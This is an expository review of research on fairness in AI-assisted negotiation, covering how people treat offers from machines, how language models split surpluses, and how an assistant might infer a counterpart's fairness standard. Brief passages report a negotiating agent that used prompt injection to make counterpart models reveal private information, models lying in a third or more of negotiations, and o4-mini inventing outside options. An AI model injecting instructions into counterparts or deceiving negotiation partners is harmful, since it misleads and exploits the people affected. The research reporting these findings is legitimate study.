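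Participants did not clearly object to a model that rejected offers on someone's behalf. Their ratings for the lowest offers leaned slightly towards disapproval, so a small objection is possible. But a user whose assistant turns down a poor offer need not expect the counterpart to think the assistant has overstepped.

### Whether a person receives the machine's share

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of earlier experiments with machines and found that they differed widely in what happened to the money the machine earned and in what participants were told about it. They compared several arrangements in an experiment with 1,198 people. A summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, reports that dictators were almost twice as willing to share with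 a machine when a person would receive its earnings as when they had no information about the earnings. Without that information, people tended to believe whatever justified keeping more for themselves.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested whether a human beneficiary also matters when the two sides can make counteroffers. They recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka and assigned 26 to each of three conditions. Participants bargained with each other, with an agent based on GPT-5.4 whose points went to nobody, or with the same agent when its points might go to another participant.

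In each of ten rounds, the two sides divided 100 points. The first mover made an offer, the second mover could reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first mover could then make a final offer. At the second stage, each point was worth 60 percent of its original value to the first mover and 40 percent to the second mover. At the third stage, it was worth 36 and 16 percent, respectively.

Almost nobody offered as little as 16 points, the opening offer on which purely selfish players would settle at once. At the third stage, the first mover could keep practically all 100 points, worth 36 at the first stage. To prevent this, the second mover would have to offer 60 points at the second stage, also worth 36 to the first mover. The second mover would keep the other 40 points, worth 16 to them at the first stage, and so should accept an opening offer of 16.

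| | Person against person | Agent, nobody gets its points | Agent, a participant may get its points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below half | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Rounds without a deal | 11 of 130 | 5 of 260 | 0 of 260 |

People offered less to the agent than to each other, and their average offer to the agent was no different when another participant might get its points. Overall, they showed no clear difference in how they responded to low offers from a person and low offers from an agent whose points would go to no one. But when another participant might get the agent's points, they accepted nearly all of its low offers.

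The agent opened by offering the responder 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. A responder who rejected 40 could at best match its value by keeping all 100 points at the second stage. In the condition without a beneficiary, all 18 people's rejections cost the responder money, judging by the counteroffers they made next.

The rise in acceptance comes from a small number of decisions. Responders rejected 18 of 129 low offers without a beneficiary and three of 126 with one, and only 26 people took part in each condition. One or two participants who kept rejecting low offers could account for much of the gap, although it remains statistically significant when the analysis allows for repeated decisions by the same person. Participants also had to infer that the agent's points might go to someone else, because the instructions said only that their own pay might depend on what an agent earned against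 another participant. Most said afterwards that they had understood this, but many said it had not affected their decisions much.

Participants' beliefs do not explain these differences well. Before playing, they predicted similar opening offers from people and from the agent. Those in the two agent conditions overestimated how generous both would be. Afterwards, people who had bargained with the agent reported less anger and disappointment than those who had bargained with people, and fewer said they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers.

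### Reconciling the results

Rejecting an unfair offer punishes whoever is responsible for it, but also denies money to whoever would have received it, who may be a different person. Sanfey's computer had no owner to punish, so an angry responder had less to gain from rejecting its offers. In Osaka, the person who might have received the money was a bystander who had not chosen the offer, so rejecting it might have seemed unkind. Low offers should be easier to accept in both cases.

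An assistant's user chose it, may have told it what to ask for, and keeps what it wins. This situation is closest to the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, in which people demanded almost the same minimum from ChatGPT as from a person. The tolerance people showed a computer in 2003 is therefore a poor guide to how they will treat an assistant.

Counterparts may hold the user less responsible than if the user had made the offer personally. *AI-induced indifference* (2025) reports experiments in which people blamed an AI less than a person for unfair behaviour. Dvorak and colleagues found that people were about equally generous whether the other player had chosen to delegate the decision to ChatGPT or a random draw had assigned it, so their behaviour gave no sign that they held delegators responsible.

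Some evidence does not fit this explanation. In Osaka, people rejected low offers about as often from an agent with no beneficiary as from a person, although there was nobody to punish. The expected difference appeared only in the last five rounds, when people became more willing to accept the agent's offers than a person's. The results of Borthakur and colleagues are also hard to explain this way if no person gained from the AI's share. Their game had 21 rounds, so some responders may have rejected offers hoping for better ones later.

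The way researchers make the comparison could also affect the results. In both Sanfey's and Dvorak's studies, each participant responded to both people and machines, which may have encouraged participants to treat the two differently. A translator who receives an offer from the designer's assistant has no matching offer from the designer to compare it with.

### What people offer to a machine

Experiments agree more about what people offer, which is slightly less when a machine will respond. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, proposers offered 4.81 out of 10 when a person would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. In Osaka, offers dropped by 3.5 points out of 100. The same proportional drops in the brochure negotiation would cost the designer about 28 and 35.

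The first of these drops occurred even though a person received ChatGPT's share, so proposers were not just ignoring a machine that had no use for money. They said they cared less about equality when a model decided for the other player. Having a beneficiary did not raise average offers in Osaka either. This seems to conflict with the finding that dictators share much more with a machine when a person receives its earnings, but proposers, unlike dictators, also have to allow for rejection.

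People may also defer to a machine about prices. Fu and colleagues report that Shen and Jin (2024) found consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had proposed the price, because they thought the algorithm was better informed. Chen and Huang (2026) had people negotiate wholesale prices with language models, and the results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. The models secured higher prices when the human buyers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

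### Delegating a negotiation

People are fairly willing to let a model decide for them. Dvorak and colleagues let some participants delegate their decisions to ChatGPT. These participants delegated 38 percent of decisions when the other player would know about it and 41 percent when the other player would not. Delegating also meant they didn't have to write a justification, so these figures may overstate how much they trusted the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the appropriateness of open delegation at 2.48 and hidden delegation at 2.60.

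Some participants could personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about their preferences, such as fairness versus efficiency and selfishness versus altruism. Knowing that the model reflected its user's preferences made no clear difference to how other players treated it. These players also doubted that it represented the user adequately.

Delegation could change what users ask for. Someone who writes instructions in advance may think about the other side more calmly than someone who has just received an insulting offer, and so settle on a fairer figure. But an assistant also makes it easier to demand a lot, because the user doesn't defend the demand in person. The ChatGPT experiment cannot show which effect is stronger, because participants who delegated did not specify the offer they wanted. An assistant should therefore not assume that a user's opening instruction is the division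 they would accept as fair after talking to the counterpart.

### What changes when the counterpart knows

Some of these reactions depend on knowing that a machine is involved. When players in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people in all five games, even though many of them expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. Disclosure can therefore cost users a little money, which gives them a motive to conceal the assistant. Whether an assistant may conceal itself depends on what it owes the other party.

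Hiding that the negotiator is an AI might not work anyway. Independent raters could rarely identify ChatGPT's decisions from the decisions alone, but in four of the five games they did better than chance once they saw its written reasons. Those reasons came from an early 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models write more naturally, but a negotiating assistant has to send many messages, which give a suspicious counterpart plenty to examine.

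Disclosure also makes the counterpart's standard harder to infer. Suppose the translator would offer the designer 500 in person but offers the assistant 470. The assistant might conclude that the translator does not believe in equal shares, when the translator may just be less generous to a machine. Disclosure seems to affect the offers a counterpart makes more than the smallest offer they will accept, at least when a person receives the machine's share.

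An assistant that discloses that it is an AI should also say that the user will receive the money, since people who know nothing about a machine's earnings tend to assume whatever suits them. In Osaka, the possibility that someone else would benefit made people more willing to accept low offers but did not make their own offers more generous. It might therefore be easier for the designer's assistant to get its own proposal accepted than to get a better one from the translator.

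## How language models divide money when they negotiate

Many users will not tell their assistant what they consider a fair division, so it will fall back on whatever its language model tends to propose and accept. Researchers have had models play ultimatum games, haggle over prices and negotiate against people, and these tendencies mostly do not look like a fairness standard. A model with a fairness standard would divide the same money in much the same way whichever side it was on and whatever language it used.

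### The language of the negotiation

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of different models play 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. A third were ultimatum games about dividing 100 units, with 360 games in each language.

| Language | Average opening offer | Games in which the responder accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88% |
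| Punjabi | 38.0 | 87% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84% |

Proposers offered about 5 units less in Punjabi than in English, a gap that would be more than 50 on the brochure fee. Their opening offers in Gujarati were almost the same as in English, but responders accepted less often.

The comparison with English is flawed because only the prompts for the other languages included an instruction about language. They named the language each model should speak and bargain in, then added "Negotiate accordingly." A model could take this wording as a cue to act out a stereotype. But the Hindi and Gujarati prompts had the same wording, and Punjabi offers were clearly lower than offers in those languages. Punjabi offers were still the lowest when the researchers rephrased the instruction or wrote it in Punjabi.

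The pattern did not appear in a haggling game where a buyer and a seller had 20 units of surplus to divide. Sellers got between 7.1 and 8.2 units in all four languages, a difference that chance could easily produce. Language therefore changed how the models played one game but did not give them a different standard that they applied in every game.

The paper tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were already old when it appeared. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, in a game about cooperation. The language of the prompt affected how strongly the models reacted to the size of the payoffs. The researchers warn against reading this as a cultural effect, since it may come from the particular wording in each language. The same caution applies to the low Punjabi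 offers. To show that a model has absorbed Punjabi speakers' idea of fairness, researchers would have to compare its offers with theirs.

### What different models offer

The choice of model can matter far more than the choice of language. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to divide sums from 10 to 10,000 dollars in an ultimatum game. Depending on the prompt, the model played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI. The researchers also asked for the smallest share the model would accept or advise a person to accept.

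| Model | Average offer | Offer advised to a person dividing $1,000 with another person | Average minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 4% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33% | 47% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 23% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 60% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 55% | 36% |

The figures in the middle column are estimates calculated from the researchers' regression. By these estimates, different models could advise the same person to offer anywhere from 40 to 600 dollars out of 1,000. Most people would reject the lowest offer, and the highest gives away more than half.

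Few of these models seem to follow any fairness standard. Llama 3.3 offered 44 percent on average but would accept 10 percent, whereas a model following an equal-split standard would offer half and refuse anything much lower. Its offers also changed with the framing. With 10 dollars to divide with another AI, it offered about 92 percent when playing for itself but advised a person to offer about 20 percent.

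The models' stated reasons suggest that they made generous offers to avoid rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI the other $9 to make a deal more likely. Models often described such offers as fair, but mainly treated fairness as a way to get them accepted. Araujo and Uhlig point out that a stated reason is weak evidence of how a model arrived at a number, but in a later version of the paper they conclude that the very generous offers reflect the risk of rejection. If so, the models misjudged that risk, because offering far more than half adds little to the chance of acceptance and puts some people off.

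The extremes may be limited to the models tested, most of which were small enough to run on a laptop. Gu repeated the experiment with the versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two Gemini models that ordinary customers use. All five offered between 30 and 47 percent, which is close to what people offer, and they offered more when the responder was human. Gu suggests that alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful and polite, has moved their offers closer to those people make. But the companies also add hidden instructions to these products, which could have the same effect.

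A model's average offer can be in the human range even if the model judges poorly when to offer more. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten leading models with human proposers in both games and found that only five behaved strategically, offering more when the other player could refuse, as the German students did with their Egyptian partners.

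### Trading chips one for one

People and models can also earn similar amounts from very different offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people in the United States with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built program. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other colour. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could profit by selling them to someone who valued them more. The people earned real money from their gains.

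The program was a Bayesian agent. It kept a list of the values the other players might hold, with a probability for each. Whenever someone accepted or refused a trade, it removed the values that were inconsistent with that choice. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for itself.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o 62 percent. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent and Gemini 42 to 45 percent. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and more of their proposals would have cost them money. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

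Qian and colleagues read the one-for-one trades as a sign of fairness norms, and many participants said they had tried to be fair. But trading equal numbers of chips can benefit one player much more than the other. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to the seller and 60 to the buyer, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. Swapping ten blue chips for ten green ones then gains the seller 3 dollars and the buyer 1. Players could not see each other's values, so the only equality both could check was in the number of chips. Qian and colleagues accept that one-for-one trades may also appeal partly because they are easy to work out.

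Every group contained only one kind of player. GPT-4o lost little by being generous because the other players in its group were equally generous. If it had made the same offers to people who insisted on one-for-one trades, it would probably have earned less than they did. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and later results show that some newer models bargain much harder.

### The price of a bicycle

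Bergemann and colleagues measured how five models from 2024 and 2025 divide a surplus when they haggle over a price. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, and for 400 of them, some price would have benefited both sides. The seller always named the first price.

OpenAI's o3 won the tournament, getting 47 percent of the surplus as a buyer and 77 percent as a seller. As a seller, it opened at three times its minimum price on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 24 percent of the surplus as a buyer and closed 86 percent of the possible deals, compared with o3's 98 percent.

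If the models divided the surplus on the bicycle, which could sell for anything from 60 to 100, as they did in the tournament, the price would depend heavily on who was negotiating:

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Seller's share of the surplus | Price of the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | o3 | 38% | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 52% | 81 |
| o3 | o3 | 68% | 87 |
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 95 |

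When copies of DeepSeek-V3 negotiated with each other, the buyer and seller came close to equal gains, but when copies of o3 did, the seller got about two thirds of the gains. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, got 58 percent as a seller. The models took as much as their role and their opponent allowed rather than converging on one idea of a fair price.

Some models accepted prices worse than their own limit. In a third of the cases, no price could benefit both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5 percent of the time.

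Models in the tournament carried out the same expert advice, such as opening aggressively and conceding slowly, very differently. Because every prompt included this kind of advice, the tournament does not show how the models would bargain without guidance.

### Instructions from the user

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) instead kept the model the same and varied the instructions. They invited 253 people to write prompts for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, then had every agent negotiate with every other over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version later published in a journal covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

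The researchers had another model rate how much each prompt emphasised *warmth*, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, which covered several issues, they also earned more on average, because agents earned little or nothing when a negotiation failed. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more.

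Warmth does not seem to have won the warm agent's user a fairer share of each deal. It kept the other side negotiating, often at a cost. This need not conflict with the poor results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded quickly and also closed fewer deals, because an agent can be friendly without conceding much. The MIT researchers concluded that agents needed both warmth and a willingness to press for their own interests. Warmth may not explain all of the benefit, since the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways.

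One of the agents that claimed the most value relied on *prompt injection*, which means putting instructions in a message so that the counterpart's model follows them. It used these instructions to get counterparts to reveal their private information. A large share of the surplus can therefore reflect a weakness in the other side's software.

A single line in a prompt can change how agents divide money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated negotiations between companies in a supply chain. The agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, but took about three rounds, while theory predicted little more than one. A company can tell its agent how patient to be, regardless of what a delay would actually cost the company. This setting accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the agents divided the money. The most patient setting was not always best,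 because the best choice depended on the agent's role and the model.

### GPT-5 against business students

For *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with students at an elite American business school who had just taken a negotiation course. In one exercise, a property sale, GPT-5 was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers. GPT-5 captured an average of 60.3 percent of the surplus in the 68 negotiations the researchers analysed. Some of its advantage could come from being the buyer rather than from skill.

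The other exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with seven issues. Students played both the recruiter and the candidate against GPT-5, and had received coaching on this type of negotiation immediately beforehand. They took 53.8 percent of the surplus over 40 negotiations, which is not clearly different from half. GPT-5 used extra software that tracked both sides' interests and planned each round. It had also used this software in half of the property negotiations, where the software made no clear difference to GPT-5's share.

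Zhu and colleagues then had 13 models negotiate against each other and measured how often they lied. Without the extra software, the rate was about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 11 percent for Grok 4. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 50 percent in those negotiations, compared with 23 percent when there were several issues. The researchers suggest that arguments about price rest on claims nobody can check, such as another buyer's offer or an urgent need for money.

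If a counterpart is one of these models, its claim that the normal price is 500 may be made up, even though it sounds like an appeal to custom.

Lying seems to have gained the models very little. A one-unit increase in the gap between two models' lie rates was associated with a 3.2 percentage point larger share of the surplus. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, a realistic gap would correspond to less than one point. Models with better reputation scores captured less of the surplus. Scores ranged only from the mid 0.5s to about 0.65, and a gap of 0.1 was associated with a share about 2.3 points smaller. But it is unclear which caused which, because an agent that gives more away may make a better impression.

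### Whether models adjust to the other side

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested whether four small OpenAI models bargain hard while still responding to the counterpart's situation. The buyer of a house would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would take no less than $225,000. Neither knew the other's limit. In an earlier experiment with the same set-up, people typically settled at $230,000, which splits the surplus equally.

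Each model then negotiated against itself 100 times. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at 225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. The price was about 226,300 for o4-mini and 228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Sellers based on several of the models often disclosed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

Shah and colleagues also varied the two sides' outside options and time pressure. A seller with a good alternative and plenty of time should be able to hold out for a higher price than one who must sell today. Yet three models each settled at the same price whether the seller was strong or weak: GPT-4.1-mini at 232,500, GPT-4.1-nano at 235,000 and GPT-4o-mini at 225,000. The typical price for o4-mini was higher when the seller was weak (235,000) than when the seller was strong (226,300).

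When Shah and colleagues left out the description of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-mini's price dropped to 225,000 in all six of their scenarios. The models' prices therefore depended on context, contrary to what the paper's summary suggests. They changed with details that did not affect the surplus, but mostly did not change with bargaining power, which should have mattered.

Newer models do not always go to extremes, but they can still be rigid. The GPT-5.4 agent in Osaka opened with offers close to the human average, but it made the same offer almost every time. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that other general-purpose models often give way to hostile counterparts.

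As language models become more capable, their negotiations produce larger total gains, but strong models also extract more from weak ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found this in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, after running more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, bargained over treaties or allocated a budget. The change from fair to exploitative play occurs among current frontier models. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help it bargain.

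Liang and Xu found that the company behind a model was a more reliable predictor of who would gain than the model's capability. Both results may hold, since Liang and Xu studied negotiations over supply contracts, and Zhang and colleagues found that the type of game matters. Either way, a user cannot use an assistant's rank on general tests to predict how it will divide a surplus.

o3 took 88 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68 percent against a copy of itself, but it may have followed the same plan both times and met less resistance from Flash, the weaker model. These experiments show how models react to weakness, pressure and leverage. None of them changed the counterpart's fairness standard while keeping its bargaining position the same. That kind of test would be needed to find out whether a model would make a different offer to a translator who sincerely believes in equal shares.

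### One model acting for many users

A person who concedes too easily harms only themselves, and across a market, people who ask for too little are offset by others who ask for too much. A widely used assistant, however, repeats its habits in every negotiation. If it gave away 20 more on a fee of 1,000 than the designers it represented would have chosen, no individual designer would notice, but a million designers would lose 20 million in total. Araujo and Uhlig note that a handful of companies dominate the market for language models, so the biases of a few models could affect many deals.

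A shared default could also make agreement easier. If the designer and the translator used the same assistant and it applied the same standard for both, their claims would no longer add up to more than the fee, and they could settle at once. But they might disagree with the standard, and both might be unaware that the assistant had chosen it for them.

But using the same model on both sides does not guarantee a common standard. Two copies of o3 gave the seller about two thirds of the surplus, and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini gave the buyer of the house all of it. A user who always sells could consistently lose to users of the same product who always buy. One way to check for this is to have the model propose a division of the brochure fee first as the designer's assistant and then as the translator's. If it proposes 600 to 400 in the designer's favour as the designer's assistant but 500 each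 as the translator's, it is choosing whichever argument most favours the person it is assisting.

Outcomes may vary more than the small number of models suggests, because users give their agents different instructions. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf, and the outcomes varied more than when people negotiated with each other. This should ease the worry that every deal will come out the same, but it also means that users who write good prompts can gain at the expense of those who don't.

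Counterparts will learn a model's habits too. The proposers in Grenoble and Delhi had to learn how little they could offer from a series of new partners. But someone who learns what one copy of an assistant will accept knows roughly what it will accept for every other user who has kept the default. Qian and colleagues expect people to bargain more aggressively once they realise that a model concedes easily. They also worry that people who repeatedly face highly extractive agents will stop making fair offers, even to each other.

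## Working out which standard the counterpart holds

When the translator turns down 450 and asks for 500, the designer's assistant cannot observe the reason. It can list the possible reasons, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities as the translator says and does more. Estimating a counterpart's fairness standard from its words and actions is called *norm inference*, and it is usually done with Bayes' rule. The assistant multiplies each reason's probability by the probability of the new observation if that reason were true, then rescales the results to sum to one.

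### One demand for 500

Suppose the assistant considers four kinds of translator. Three each sincerely hold a different standard from the running example, and the fourth is an opportunist. Before the translator makes any demand, the assistant assigns a 40 percent probability to the translator sincerely holding the equal-shares standard and 20 percent to each of the other three kinds.

It then estimates how likely each kind of translator is to demand 500. Most believers in equal shares would, though a few might open higher. An opportunist would be just as likely to, because that standard pays the translator the most. Someone who believes in equal gains thinks 450 is fair and would ask for 500 only to leave room for haggling. A believer in shares by contribution thinks 400 is fair and would be even less likely to ask for 500.

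| Kind of translator | Probability before | Chance of demanding 500 | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40% | 0.6 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Equal gains | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 10% |
| Shares by contribution | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Opportunist | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 29% |

The products add up to 0.42, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The demand almost rules out shares by contribution as the translator's standard. But sincere equal-sharers were twice as likely as opportunists before the demand, and they still are. Hearing the demand ten more times would not help tell them apart, because both kinds of translator would repeat it. If the assistant had started by assuming that opportunists were twice as common, it would still believe that after the demand.

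### Separating sincere parties from opportunists

To tell a sincere equal-sharer from an opportunist, the assistant needs to see behavior that is more likely from one than the other. The best test is a case where equal shares would cost the translator money. On a second brochure, for example, the translator might work 30 hours and the designer 20, with their outside options swapped as well. A sincere equal-sharer would still ask for 500, whereas an opportunist would now argue for shares by contribution and ask for 600. If the chance of asking for 500 is 0.7 for the equal-sharer and 0.1 for each of the other types, a second request for 500 raises the probability that the translator is an equal-sharer to 90 percent and lowers the probability of an opportunist to 6 percent. Cappelen and colleagues used the same logic when they varied investments and luck to identify the standards of Norwegian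 students.

Most negotiations have no second brochure, so the assistant needs other evidence of the translator's standard. It could ask what the translator would consider fair if the hours were reversed, but the translator gives up nothing by answering a hypothetical question. If half of all opportunists guessed the purpose of the question and answered 500, that answer would move the ratio only from 2:1 to 2.8:1. The assistant would get better evidence by offering to sign the same rule for the next few jobs before anyone knows who will do more work on them. An opportunist would hesitate to sign unless they expected to always do less work.

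A translator's past deals can also show whether they believe in equal shares, if the deals include jobs where they did most of the work. Deals in which equal shares paid them best don't help. The translator's reasons are useful when they also apply to other terms. A translator who says that partners should share equally ought also to accept half of a printing bill or a late penalty, and the assistant can ask whether they would.

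Talk alone is weak evidence because both sides know how the listener will use it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites Crawford and Sobel's (1982) result that when two parties systematically want different things, one may be able to convey only the broad outline of what it knows. The translator can credibly convey that 400 is too low, but they would say 500 whether their true figure was 470 or 500.

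Answering honestly can also lead to a worse deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, included a careful rule-based agent that never disclosed its limit. It scored an average of 0.70 on a scale where 0 means settling exactly at that limit. When the agent was given one extra sentence stating its limit, and nothing else changed, every agreement settled at the limit. A translator who admits that 450 would be fair runs a similar risk, so an evasive answer doesn't show that the translator is opportunistic.

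Questions are still worth asking, since some people answer frankly and others reveal something by how they avoid answering. Shah and colleagues found that active listening and sympathetic probing was the main tactic in 30 percent of human negotiations over a house but in fewer than 5 percent of any model's. They also found that o4-mini invented outside options in 7 percent of its negotiations and people did so in 3 percent of theirs, so the assistant should not assume every supporting claim is true.

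An AI counterpart's public claims can differ from its private aims even when nobody intends to deceive. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), model agents bargaining over priority in traffic kept private targets that differed from the positions they announced, even in a condition labelled "Both-Fair".

A counterpart's actions can also be misleading evidence of its fairness standard. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a conversation in which a Claude Sonnet agent accepted a loss-making offer even though it recommended rejecting the offer in its own explanation. In another, a seller with a cost of 22.4 faced a buyer who valued the item at 26.6. The seller turned down 26, which would have given it 3.6 of the 4.2 available. It did not know the buyer's value, and when the offer was 25, it had reasoned that it should push for more because the buyer was already raising its offers. An assistant that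 interpreted this refusal as a judgement about fairness would conclude that the seller considered 86 percent of the surplus too little.

### Believing in the standard that pays

So far every translator has been either sincere or opportunistic. But real people often come to believe in whichever standard favours them, which psychologists call *self-serving bias*.

*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes a questionnaire by Messick and Sentis (1979) that closely resembles the brochure case. One person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10 hours. Participants who imagined working the 10 hours thought they deserved $35.24 on average, almost exactly in proportion to their hours. Those who imagined working the 7 hours thought the other person deserved $30.29, about halfway between equal and proportional pay.

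Van Avermaet (1974) found a similar pattern with real money. Participants who had worked twice as long as a partner and completed twice as much kept $4.68 of $7, or two thirds. Those who had done half as much as their partner kept $3.33, or nearly half. The instructions did not ask for a fair division, so selfishness may explain part of the pattern.

Thompson and Loewenstein had 21 pairs of business students negotiate a wage as union and management. Both sides read the same five pages. Before negotiating, each student privately wrote down the wage they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. The average was $10.61 on the union side and $10.46 on the management side. The 15-cent gap was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. But the average strike lasted 7.4 days, and a seven-day strike cost the union about $595,000 and management more than $1.4 million. Pairs who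 disagreed more about the fair wage had longer strikes.

Stubbornness might explain why some people both hold extreme views and refuse to settle. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, addressed this possibility by varying when participants learned which side they were on. Everyone read the same 27 pages of evidence from a case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Some learned their role before reading and others only afterwards. Pairs who learned their roles first were less likely to settle.

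Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction. One of their statistical analyses shifted much of the weight towards no effect. They still considered the replication successful and attributed the effect to participants giving more weight to legal arguments that favoured their own side.

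*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998) used the same lawsuit to test a remedy. The 49 pairs had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. Pairs that never agreed got the award a real judge had chosen. Before negotiating, the participants in 23 of the pairs listed the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
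|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 of 26 (35%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Simply telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier work. They expected the other side to be biased and thought themselves immune.

The remedy may not change beliefs about fairness. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, had 468 law students act for one side of an injury case. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would award, but their views of a fair settlement stayed biased. If the translator overestimates what other clients would pay, a similar exercise might therefore correct the estimate, but it is less likely to change a belief that equal shares are fair.

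Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report evidence that professional negotiators also show self-serving bias, drawn from talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers had asked both sides which other districts were comparable to their own. In lecture notes on the study, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) points out that the answers may have been strategic. The assistant faces the same uncertainty, since a counterpart who lists convenient comparisons may sincerely believe they are fair or may have chosen them to gain an advantage.

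Self-serving bias changes what the assistant can infer from the second brochure. A biased translator might ask for 500 on the first job and 600 on the second, and sincerely believe both figures are fair. This translator could be as ready as a committed egalitarian to reject 450 on the first job, even though the switch would look like opportunism. The assistant therefore has to estimate separately whether the translator will refuse less than 500 today and whether they would keep to equal shares when it costs them money.

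Thompson and Loewenstein also found that the bias was strongest before the negotiation and weaker afterwards. Someone may soften a standard they declared at the start without having been dishonest, so the assistant should keep updating its view of which standard they hold. The designer may be just as biased in favour of shares based on contribution.

### The same standard with different facts

Two agents can follow the same fairness rule and still fail to agree. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that each have a fixed rule for how much of an item's value the buyer should keep. The seller's agent promises the buyer a share η of the value as it estimates it, m_S, so it asks for (1 − η) × m_S. The buyer's agent insists on a share σ of its own estimate, m_B, and pays at most (1 − σ) × m_B. They can trade only if

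(1 − η) × m_S ≤ (1 − σ) × m_B.

In the bicycle example, suppose both rules leave the buyer 20 percent of what the bicycle is worth to the buyer. If the seller's agent estimates that value at 100, it asks for 80. If the buyer's agent estimates it at 90, it will pay no more than 72. The sale then fails, even though the seller would have accepted 60. When both rules give the buyer the same share, this happens whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate.

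Someone watching these agents might think they disagreed about fairness. Xie's model distinguishes three problems that look alike from outside:

- The rules conflict. If the seller's agent leaves the buyer 10 percent and the buyer's agent requires 20, they cannot trade even when they agree on the value.
- The estimates differ, as they do for the bicycle.
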